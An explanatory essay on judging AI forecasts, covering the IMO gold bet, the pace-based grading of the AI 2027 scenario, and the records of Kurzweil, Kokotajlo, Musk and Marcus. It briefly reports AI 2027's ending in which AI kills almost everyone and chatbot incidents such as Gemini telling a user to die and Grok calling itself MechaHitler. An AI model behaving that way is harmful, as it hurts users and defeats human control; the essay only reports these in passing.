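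AI systems could already solve problems of this kind. Google announced in May 2025 that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and the silver-medal system solved one rated 40 in 2024. Publicly available models also did fairly well on the 2025 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the one rated 25 in the best of its four attempts. Epoch AI read the new proofs and found that most followed the obvious approach. On problem 1, which people can solve with a short geometric insight, the models used paragraphs of algebra.

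The systems had become more reliable. Each had a single submission and still produced five complete proofs, although no program can check proofs written in ordinary language.

Epoch AI had warned before the contest that an easy set of problems might produce a gold that "would grab headlines", so this explanation wasn't invented afterwards. The chance of an easy year was also Christiano's reason for going up to 8%.

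Epoch AI was comparing the gold with what AI could do a few months earlier, though, while the bet compared it with expectations in 2022. The price on Manifold had reached 85% at one point before the 2025 contest. Gold carried only 0.23 bits of surprise for someone who believed that price, against 3.64 for someone who still believed Christiano's 8%. Forecasters had learned most of the news gradually over the three years in between. Yudkowsky can therefore get his full bit for the gold even if it is little evidence of progress during the summer of 2025.

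Forecasts for the hardest problem changed just as much. In 2022, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve it in any of four Olympiads. In January 2026, Cotra gave about an 80% chance that an AI would solve it in that year's contest alone, according to Planned Obsolescence.

### What the bet tested

Christiano wrote in advance that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it was a weak test of trend extrapolation, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. He also thought it was a weak test of whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. He published these caveats before he lost, which makes them more credible than if he had first offered them as a defence in 2025.

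But he did think the result would bear on the larger dispute. He wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt one, from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds and the second slightly more than doubles them, so each is an update of about one bit of evidence. He reasoned that a gold would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the steady scaling of models.

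How much the result should change anyone else's view of the two theories depends on whether the forecasts followed from them. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that they did, and that otherwise both theories would give gold the same 12% chance. Gold then has a probability of 13% on Yudkowsky's theory (a quarter of 16% plus three-quarters of 12%) and 11% on Christiano's. The evidence for Yudkowsky's theory shrinks to 0.24 bits, which moves even odds to about 54 to 46. The one-in-four figure is made up, but any doubt that the forecasts followed from the theories weakens the evidence in this way. It doesn't reduce the credit Yudkowsky should get for the Olympiad forecast itself, which is still one bit.

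The path to gold fits both theories. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked what in Christiano's view ruled out a shocking headline about theorem proving followed by another a year later. The silver in 2024 and the gold in 2025 could be described that way, or equally as steady improvement from four solved problems to five, with two large companies reaching the same score in the same week.

In 2021, Christiano proposed a side bet that would have tested the dispute more directly. He gave an AI that won gold only a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%, because an abrupt jump could carry an AI straight past the human level. Yudkowsky never adopted that number. If he had, Christiano would have gained log₂ (80 ÷ 50), or 0.68 bits, when the AI solved five problems, and this would have offset most of his loss.

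### Whether METR's trend would have predicted gold

After the result, a commenter on LessWrong argued that METR's time horizons had made the gold predictable. OpenAI's o3 had an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes and had come out about three months earlier. The commenter added six months because companies have models before they release them, and assumed that horizons in mathematics double every three months. Nine months therefore allowed three doublings, from 20 minutes to 160. Contestants have 90 minutes per problem on average, and gold required 83% of the points, so an AI with an 80% horizon of 160 minutes should have had a good chance of gold.

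The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Progress since o3 | Doubling time | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 160 minutes |
| 9 months | 4 months | 95 minutes |
| 9 months | 207 days (METR's long-run rate) | about 50 minutes |
| 3 months | 3 months | 40 minutes |

Only the first two rows exceed 90 minutes, and the second barely does. The commenter had some grounds for using the faster rate, since METR had reported longer horizons and faster growth in mathematics than in software. But another reader started from Deep Think's score of about 50% on the US olympiad in May and concluded that gold in July should have been out of reach.

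The commenter also claimed to have predicted the gold. Even so, the argument can't count against Christiano's forecast, because METR published its trend in 2025, three years after the bet.

Another reader asked the commenter to use the method to predict the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025. The best score at the time was 45%. The commenter predicted more than 80%, depending on when companies released new models. The final score was 72.6%, so the method correctly predicted fast progress but overestimated its speed.

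## AI 2027: grading a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* is a story about the near future that gives dates for almost every development. AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, as lead author. His co-author Eli Lifland summarises the plot in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that keep getting better at programming, and by early 2026 AI software progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. In early 2027 the systems take over coding. Over the rest of the year they automate AI research and improve themselves until they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task, which *AI 2027* calls superintelligence. The period from automated coding to superintelligence is the takeoff. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills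 almost everyone in 2030.

Most of AI 2027 gives no probabilities, so a judge can't use the Brier score or the log score on it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. The AI Futures Project estimated that real events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

### Turning dates into a pace

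Each quantity has an estimated pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that real progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation was $300bn when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the story reaches $500bn in June, and OpenAI reached it in October. On a simple reading, two months of the story took six months in reality:

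pace = months in the story ÷ months in reality = 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33

The official grade was higher, at 44%, according to a comment by Lifland on the blog Second Thoughts. The difference may come from what "June" means. In July 2025, replying to wingspan's *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), an early outside check of the scenario, Lifland had said that the dates attached to the scenario's numbers meant the end of the period, and admitted that he had never made this clear. From the start of April, it is 3 months to the end of June and 7 to the end of October, which gives 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43.

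A few months after the grading, Lifland thought the valuation was about on schedule, close to the story's $1tn for April 2026. He based this on secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies. OpenAI's official valuation was $852bn. Valuations jump when companies raise money, so the pace can look very different just before and just after a funding round.

The measured pace also depends on the starting score. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best system scored 74.5%. AI Futures Project starts from 72%, so the score rose by 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. wingspan put the best score at publication at around 65%, which makes the rise about 9.5 of 20 points, or about 48%.

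Extrapolating the trend would have missed by almost as much. A reader of wingspan's post listed the scores of successive Claude Sonnet models as 33.4% in June 2024, 49% in October and 62.3% in February 2025. At that rate, the score would have reached 84% by the end of August. The error is therefore weak evidence against the authors' judgment in particular, and the faulty tests that OpenAI later found weaken that evidence further.

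AI 2027's revenue forecast was also close to a trendline. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20bn at the end of 2025, compared with $18bn in the scenario. Extending OpenAI's growth from the figures available in late 2024 also gives $18bn, so the forecast was accurate but no better than the trend. A pace multiplier can't show this because it compares the outcome only with the scenario.

### Combining fifteen predictions

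The February grading covered 15 predictions, with a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%, depending on how they combine means and medians.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged 53%. The graders explain that their main uncertainty is what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power, and that they can track its abilities directly. That is a sensible reason to give compute less weight, and it led them to the less flattering figure. But averaging by category also lets a category of one or two rough guesses count for as much as all seven compute predictions.

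The compute predictions are partly guesswork as well. AI Futures Project thinks no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but companies disclose so little about training that this could easily be wrong.

Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as AI 2027 predicted when measured against a corrected curve, but only 0.66 times as fast when measured against the curve originally published, which contained an error. The published curve is the right one for scoring the forecasters, since anyone can find a mistake in a forecast after seeing the result. The corrected curve is more useful for judging their model of AI progress. However, it is a central curve from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, not the model's average prediction.

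Keeping up with that curve was easier in 2025 than it will be later. Lifland told AXRP that the original model gave a 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. He expects such growth eventually, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Superexponential growth looks much like ordinary exponential growth at first, then curves sharply upwards.

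The corrected curve reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. METR's figure for the Mythos preview in May was 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours by the end of the year would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or one about every six weeks. AI Futures Project also has a newer model, whose curve for the same story reaches about a working year by then, which is about 17 times as long as three working weeks. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog asked which of the two was the prediction.

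### A slow pace or a fixed delay

AI software R&D uplift, or how many times faster AI software research goes with AI's help, was graded at only 17% of the scenario's pace in February. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction.

Kokotajlo replied that the authors were being harsh on themselves. They had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR ran a trial in which open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for the start of the story. In his view, uplift had risen about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level. (Lifland wrote in the same discussion that progress was 17% slower than predicted. That would be a pace of 83% and is probably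 a slip.)

The two readings lead to very different forecasts. After nine months at a pace of 17%, uplift has reached the level it reaches in the story after a month and a half. If it continues at that pace, coding automation, which the story puts around the start of 2027, will arrive in 2035. If uplift is instead seven and a half months late but growing on schedule, coding automation will arrive in August 2027. We can't distinguish a slow pace from a fixed delay with one grading. A second grading helps because the measured pace rises over time if the delay is fixed.

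The authors graded the scenario again in August 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. The pace of 65% at the end of 2025 means events were just over three months behind the scenario. If they had stayed exactly that far behind, the pace in mid-August would have been 81%, near the middle of the new range. The grade could therefore have risen even if events only kept up with the scenario in 2026 and made up none of the time lost in 2025.

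The two gradings used different lists of predictions. In August, AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly gone well. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal AI systems. Some of the rise from 65% may come from these changes.

AI 2027's biggest error in August was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey it used showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to the authors than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. One commenter trusted the survey more, because the authors' impressions come mostly from people who react to AI news. One author agreed that people who knew nothing else should trust the survey, but added that perhaps they should have left the category out, because public awareness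 doesn't affect the pace of AI progress.

He is right that it tells us little about when superintelligence will arrive. But removing the worst miss after seeing the results makes the scenario look better, and the range of 70% to 90% already depends on the choice of measures. The commenter suggested grading public awareness separately, which would keep the miss on the record without letting it affect the dates.

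### Grades without numbers

Much of the scenario is prose, which Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves with verdicts such as "seems correct" and "broadly accurate". They judged most of these predictions to be on pace. Some of these verdicts are easy to accept. In the scenario, AI agents that can order a meal or fill in a spreadsheet appear in mid-2025 but don't catch on widely, which is roughly what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo also marked themselves down in places. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, and they put the real lead at two months or less.

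Other predictions were too easy. The authors admit that a long passage on how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Predictions like this raise accuracy figures without showing foresight. wingspan found an online tracker that gave the scenario a score of 100% in mid-2025, and complained that the predictions counted were obvious, very general or already true in April. JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting* later cited a figure of 91% from a tracker that had assessed only 18% of the predictions.

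Vague wording also allows generous grading. AI 2027 says companies update their models "frequently", and a reader graded this B or B-minus because the scenario didn't say how often. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The authors call this a potential counterexample, but they think users partly provoked it, and a footnote in the scenario excludes behaviour that users deliberately provoke.

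AI Futures Project graded the prediction that AI could help terrorists design bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk ratings. A reader of its blog objected that both companies had described this as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter protection. The reader added that the studies were mostly about helping novices and gave little evidence that AI could help them enough to make them dangerous.

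Another reader found a conflict between the prose and the numbers in AI 2027. Several passages that the authors marked as accurate describe a model called Agent-1. As this reader understood the AI 2027 graph, Agent-1 needs an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. Even the Mythos preview, in May 2026, reached only 3.1 hours. If that reading is right, the prose can be on schedule only because it also fits much weaker systems than the authors had in mind.

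The August grading included a clear miss. In the chapter for mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, and the authors thought they would have heard if this had happened. But they said the scenario was "basically right" that Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. The post supports this verdict with a gap of four months in one version and seven in another. Without a stated margin, readers can't tell what gap would have counted as wrong.

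Forecasters can make prose predictions easier to score by attaching probabilities or splitting them into separate questions. Cotra gave a probability for each practical task in Planned Obsolescence, so anyone can score those predictions. Traders on Manifold turned some of AI 2027's claims into separate questions. At one point, they gave the leading company's revenue forecast a 70% chance of being right and put the chance of China nationalising its AI research at 9%, according to Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*.

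An outside grader can also say in advance what would change the grade. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted AGI by 2027, and specifies what evidence would reverse each verdict. It lists three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

### The most likely year and the median

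Many readers took the title as a forecast that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. The authors' median dates, by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, were mostly later than that. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs these dates, largely from public statements.

| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
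| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The story's timeline therefore matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but was a year earlier than his median by the time they published. It was always much earlier than Lifland's. There are no separate dates for the other authors, though Lifland told wingspan in July 2025 that the team's medians ranged from roughly 2028 to 2033. He told AXRP that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and that nearly everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

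The most likely year, or mode, can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. The forecaster can therefore write a story set in 2027 and still expect AGI to arrive later, without contradiction.

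Several newspapers missed this distinction in early 2026 when they reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. They compared the old most likely year with a new median, and some used the results for Lifland's assumptions instead of Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by two or three years since publication. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that his median for an automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers.

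If 2027 passes without AGI, that will barely count against AI 2027's probabilities. The forecaster in the example gave AGI that year a 16% chance, and a sceptic might give it 2%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the sceptic gains 0.22 bits on the forecaster, enough to move even odds between them to about 54 to 46 in the sceptic's favour. If it does arrive, the forecaster gains 3 bits on the sceptic.

Mistakes in the details are weak evidence too, because a detailed story is almost certain to get some of them wrong. If ten unrelated details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 11%. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem. Lifland gives the example of very strange events that have a 3% chance of happening each month. A story made up of only the likelier outcomes would never include one, but there is a 63% chance that at least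 one will happen in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027. He thinks AI 2027 probably should have included more strange events.

AI 2027 was written in the hope that it would "rhyme with reality", which is hard to judge. Its grading method first checks whether events are roughly on track or going in a different direction. Only if they are on track does it calculate a pace and stretch the remaining dates to fit. But the method gives no threshold for "roughly on track", so a pace of 65%, 40% or 20% could delay the predicted takeoff without counting against the scenario. This could be fixed by naming a pace below which the scenario would be abandoned, along with a few events that would show it was heading the wrong way.

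### Evidence about a takeoff that has not begun

To turn a pace into a date, AI Futures Project stretches the time since April 2025:

new date = April 2025 + (story's date − April 2025) ÷ pace

It puts coding automation at the start of 2027 for this purpose. The table applies the same formula to superintelligence at the end of 2027.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | October 2028 | October 2030 |
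| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The 50% row is close to what wingspan suggested in July 2025, when progress on the two benchmarks in the scenario's first chapter seemed to be taking twice as long as predicted. Lifland agreed that the results were a reason to expect slightly longer timelines, but thought wingspan was concluding too much from a few early data points.

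In February, the authors adjusted the dates in the table because they expected spending on computing power and the hiring of researchers to slow down. This moved the predicted takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Since August, their forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as technically possible.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the pace before the takeoff also applies during it. A commenter on Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which AI improves fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly transforms everything, and argued that the first doesn't imply the second. Progress in 2025 depended mostly on people, money and chips, while the takeoff depends on how much AI can speed up AI research and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*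 similarly criticizes the story for assuming without argument that high benchmark scores lead to practical improvements and then to much faster research.

As with AI Digest's survey, if people who expect a takeoff and people who don't predicted much the same things for 2025, the results can't help us choose between them. Second Thoughts claimed that the two camps' predictions would not diverge until AI became very powerful. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence before then, and the blogger changed "not diverge" to "not diverge much". Lifland expects plenty of evidence, but fears that people won't change their minds because none of it will be obvious.

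He also argued on AXRP that the pace before a takeoff should be some evidence of the takeoff's speed. If AI automates coding soon, that will have taken relatively little extra computing power and few new ideas, so the steps from there to superintelligence may need less as well. This is a reasonable argument for some connection, but it doesn't justify stretching both periods by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't do so in their own forecasts. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate of takeoff length was about one year and Lifland's was about two.

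Uplift would be the best early evidence, because a takeoff requires AI to speed up its own development, but estimates of uplift vary widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made their coding four times as fast on average. A METR study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of two times in August. These estimates are all for coding, and the speedup for AI research as a whole is smaller because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

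AI Futures Project now uses coding uplift to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. In the simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months, by Kokotajlo's estimate, until coding is 20 times as fast. If uplift is 2 in August 2026, as he estimates, reaching 20 takes a little over four doublings, which gives a forecast of May 2028. A starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

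Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates, and that the scenario's pace gave a fairly similar one. He took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the methods are less independent than they look, because he chose the assumptions for all three models. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may still have been biased towards their existing views.

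In February they guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

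## Public forecasters and their records

Nobody can check yet whether a takeoff is coming, so some readers of *AI 2027* asked how well its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had done before. His 2021 essay covered the years up to 2026, and many people who follow AI thought it had held up very well. They trusted him because of his reputation. Forecasters build a reputation through a few memorable predictions, their standing in a field, or publicly staking their name or money on a claim. Readers can instead trust forecasters for their calibration, but measuring that requires many stated probabilities and someone to score them. Most of the people whose AI forecasts make the news have a reputation but no such scores.

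### Ray Kurzweil grades himself

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts technology by extending exponential trends in computing. In his late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

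Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the analysis of 95 predicted dates for AI, divided Ray Kurzweil's material about 2009 into 172 predictions and recruited nine volunteers, who graded them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group graded them through a volunteering site called Youtopia. He published both sets of results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He later had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements about 2019, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

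| Grader | Predictions | True or weakly true | Undecided or partly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's 86% includes the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, which he expected to come true within a year or two. He was generous about dates in general. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and defended this as only a few years off because IBM was building one to start in 2012. He argues that his critics had expected such things decades later or never, which is a good answer to someone who said "never" but not to someone who predicted 2012.

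Lateness and the way Armstrong divided up the text each explain only a little of the gap. Even if none of the "essentially correct" predictions counted and all 25 extra predictions on Armstrong's list were false, Kurzweil would still have 115 out of 172 correct, or 67%, compared with the 42% the volunteers gave him.

Most of the gap must therefore come from people judging the same predictions differently. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their shirts. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted music players and cameras as computers. One reader of Armstrong's post thought Kurzweil used "common" for anything a person could buy, even if few people had bought it.

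The volunteers may have made mistakes too, since some probably didn't know what was already on sale. Another reader suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many grades changed. That would have separated disagreements about facts from those about wording.

Many of the predictions are also closely related, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated predictions would be. In the 2019 list, the five statements that every volunteer called false were all about realistic virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images.

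Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. But nobody knows what score chance would produce on predictions like these. Among the predictions for 2019, volunteers gave the highest accuracy rating to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue, which a no-change forecast would also have got right. The gradings are good evidence that Kurzweil overrates his record, but without a baseline they are only weak evidence of how good it is.

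### The essay that made Kokotajlo's name

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes AI year by year from 2022. When *AI 2027* came out, Thane (2025), a user of the forum LessWrong, went back to the 2021 essay to decide how seriously to take the new scenario. Thane found the essay surprisingly prescient.

Thane lists many predictions that Kokotajlo got right. Kokotajlo predicted heavy investment in language-model apps, many of which wouldn't quite work, and continuing argument about how shallow the models' understanding was. He also predicted models that reason before they answer, elaborate systems built from many model calls, and trouble getting models to act independently or produce new ideas. He expected the public to dismiss frightening demonstrations because language models do so many odd things anyway.

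Thane didn't list any failures, but there were some. Kokotajlo expected that in 2025 AI would play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022, so his forecast was about three years too late. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into rival territories. This seems to have happened much less than he described, though he gave no measure that would settle it. Gary Marcus, who had also warned about AI misinformation, wrote at the start of 2025 that its effects had so far been smaller than he had feared.

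How impressive the successes are depends on what other people expected in 2021. Kokotajlo recalls that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic read the essay and thought it seemed about right. He may have had little special insight compared with them, but he had a lot compared with everyone else. The superforecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's contest that summer, for example, greatly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. Another reader in the discussion argued that good forecasting is mostly paying attention to the right thing before others do and then extrapolating in a simple way. If so, Kokotajlo deserves credit for choosing the right trend, even if he did little more than extend it.

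Luck can also make a forecaster look skilled, because people remember the scenario that came true and forget the rest. Suppose that 1,000 people write scenarios. Twenty of them have foresight, and each has a 20% chance of writing one that looks prescient five years later. The other 980 have a 1% chance each. About four prescient scenarios will come from people with foresight and about ten from luck, so a reader who picks one of these fourteen at random has only a 29% chance of finding someone with foresight.

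These numbers are invented, and the essay gets so many details right that the 1% chance assigned to a lucky writer may be far too high. But the details are not independent, since someone who correctly guessed in 2021 that language models would dominate AI would need little more luck to get several of them right.

A second success would be much stronger evidence. In the example, anyone who writes two prescient scenarios has about an 89% chance of being one of the twenty. *AI 2027* is Kokotajlo's second attempt, and its authors have graded events as somewhat behind its schedule. He also considers it more speculative than the 2021 essay. The essay extended fairly ordinary progress, while *AI 2027* does so for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion. The essay's success is therefore a decent reason to take the first part of *AI 2027* seriously, but a much weaker reason to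 believe the second part.

### Elon Musk's moving date

Elon Musk runs Tesla and the AI company xAI. His forecasts are easier to check than Kokotajlo's prose because they come with dates.

| When he said it | What he predicted | When it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Probably around the end of 2025 |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 |
| 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | Perhaps 2025, otherwise 2026 "for sure" |
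| Late 2025 | AGI at xAI | Perhaps as soon as 2026 |
| Early 2026 | "The Singularity" | 2026 |

Fortune (2024) reported the April 2024 forecast, Gizmodo (2025) the AGI forecasts, and Electrek (2026) the singularity forecast. The singularity is a supposed point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. The phrase "for sure" comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that also grades older claims.

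The forecasts for 2025 failed. The collection's author called the April 2024 claim "mostly false" but hard to evaluate, because AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Musk gave no probability, but "probably" implies more than 50%. If he meant 60%, a sceptic who said 5% would outscore him by 1.2 bits, or odds of about 2.4 to 1, so one failed forecast of this kind does limited damage to a forecaster's record.

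Saying "for sure" risks a much bigger penalty. Even if a judge generously reads it as 95%, Musk would score 4.2 bits worse than a sceptic who said 5% if the prediction has failed by the end of 2026.

Electrek complains that Musk predicts a breakthrough, misses the date and then postpones it. His date has stayed one or two years away as the years passed, though changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. If AGI ever arrives, someone who has said "next year" every year will have been right the last time, and people may remember that call. Averaging the scores from every year would count the earlier misses too. Musk also sells AI, and Fortune noted that his forecasts tend to be premature when they concern his own products.

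### Gary Marcus and the predictions that things will continue

Marcus has made more predictions than Musk and reviews them in public every year. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven of his predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3. A critic graded the same seven and gave him 3.25 points, but thought 4 would also be reasonable.

Marcus and the critic disagreed about what several predictions meant. Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, and the critic counted more than twenty. Marcus had also predicted "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". The critic marked this false because reasoning models such as o1 and o3 appeared in 2024. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as the test, that nearly everyone else expected it that year, and that it never came. He deserves credit for that, but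 he had made two predictions, because a massive advance could still have come under another name. Thane, by contrast, credited Kokotajlo's essay with predicting both a lull in 2024 and the rise of reasoning models. Loose wording lets a sympathetic grader count the same year as a success in two ways and an unsympathetic one count it as a failure.

Marcus sorted 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence, a useful step towards probabilities. A year later, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. A calibrated forecaster would expect about 15 correct if "high confidence" meant 90% and about 16 if it meant 95%, so the result is consistent with either.

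However, nine of those 17 predictions were that something would continue, such as hallucinations, reasoning errors or copyright lawsuits. Somebody who forecast no change would have got those nine right too. Three of the nine, about hallucinations, reasoning errors and unreliability, are also nearly the same prediction.

Marcus's first prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2025, "despite claims by Elon Musk to the contrary". He was right, and predicting no change does show skill when other people confidently predict change. But most people who follow AI would have agreed with him. Even the respondents to AI Digest's survey, who were unusually bullish, gave a median date of 2030 for machines that outperform people at every task. Being right when Musk was wrong therefore doesn't show that Marcus forecasts better than most people who follow AI.

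His financial predictions were less accurate, and he admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024. He then wrote, with medium confidence, that 2025 could well be the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300bn to $500bn between April and October that year. He didn't include this prediction in his count of 16 out of 17, which covered only his high-confidence predictions.

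One of his predictions for 2026 was that people will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but he added that valuations may go up before they fall. A rise in 2026 therefore can't count against him, and he gave no date by which valuations must fall. His forecast that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027 is far easier to test.

Most of the other claims in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated progress, which seems to favour sceptics like Marcus. But the collection warns that it is a convenience sample, and that people who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to expect impressive AI. Many people expect next year to be much like this one but never say so, and nobody collects those expectations.

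### Bets as public commitments

A bet removes some of this vagueness because the other side wants clear terms. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. They put up $20,000 for charity and negotiated detailed rules. Kurzweil later made a film in which an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He says his vision would then have been "essentially correct", although Kapor would win under the rules of the bet.

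Kurzweil has a point, since 2033 would be a much bigger miss for somebody who expected the test to take centuries. A bet with one deadline can't reflect this difference. If both men had assigned probabilities to many possible years, a judge could give Kurzweil credit for coming close as well as a penalty for being late.

Offering a bet is a weaker commitment than making one. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his views on AI. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered another bet after Musk's forecast of April 2024, and that an investor raised it to $10m. Musk accepted neither bet. Marcus would have risked his own money if Musk had accepted, so the offers are some evidence that Marcus meant what he said. We can infer little from Musk's silence, because $10m would hardly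 matter to him either way.

In December 2024 Marcus did make a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks for AI, ranging from following the plot of a new film, to writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

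The stakes show how confident Brundage was. He breaks even only if his chance of winning is at least

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) = 91%

The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because he should take the bet if he thinks his chance of winning is above 9%. The terms are followed by a request that readers not infer his beliefs from the odds.

To reach the threshold of eight tasks, Brundage needs AI to do at least one of the three that call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre science with little or no human help, because there are only seven other tasks on the list. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If Brundage's probability was 91%, his log score will be 2.4 bits better than the crowd's if he wins and 3.2 bits worse if he loses.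 That is a lot of evidence from a single question, because the two probabilities are so far apart.

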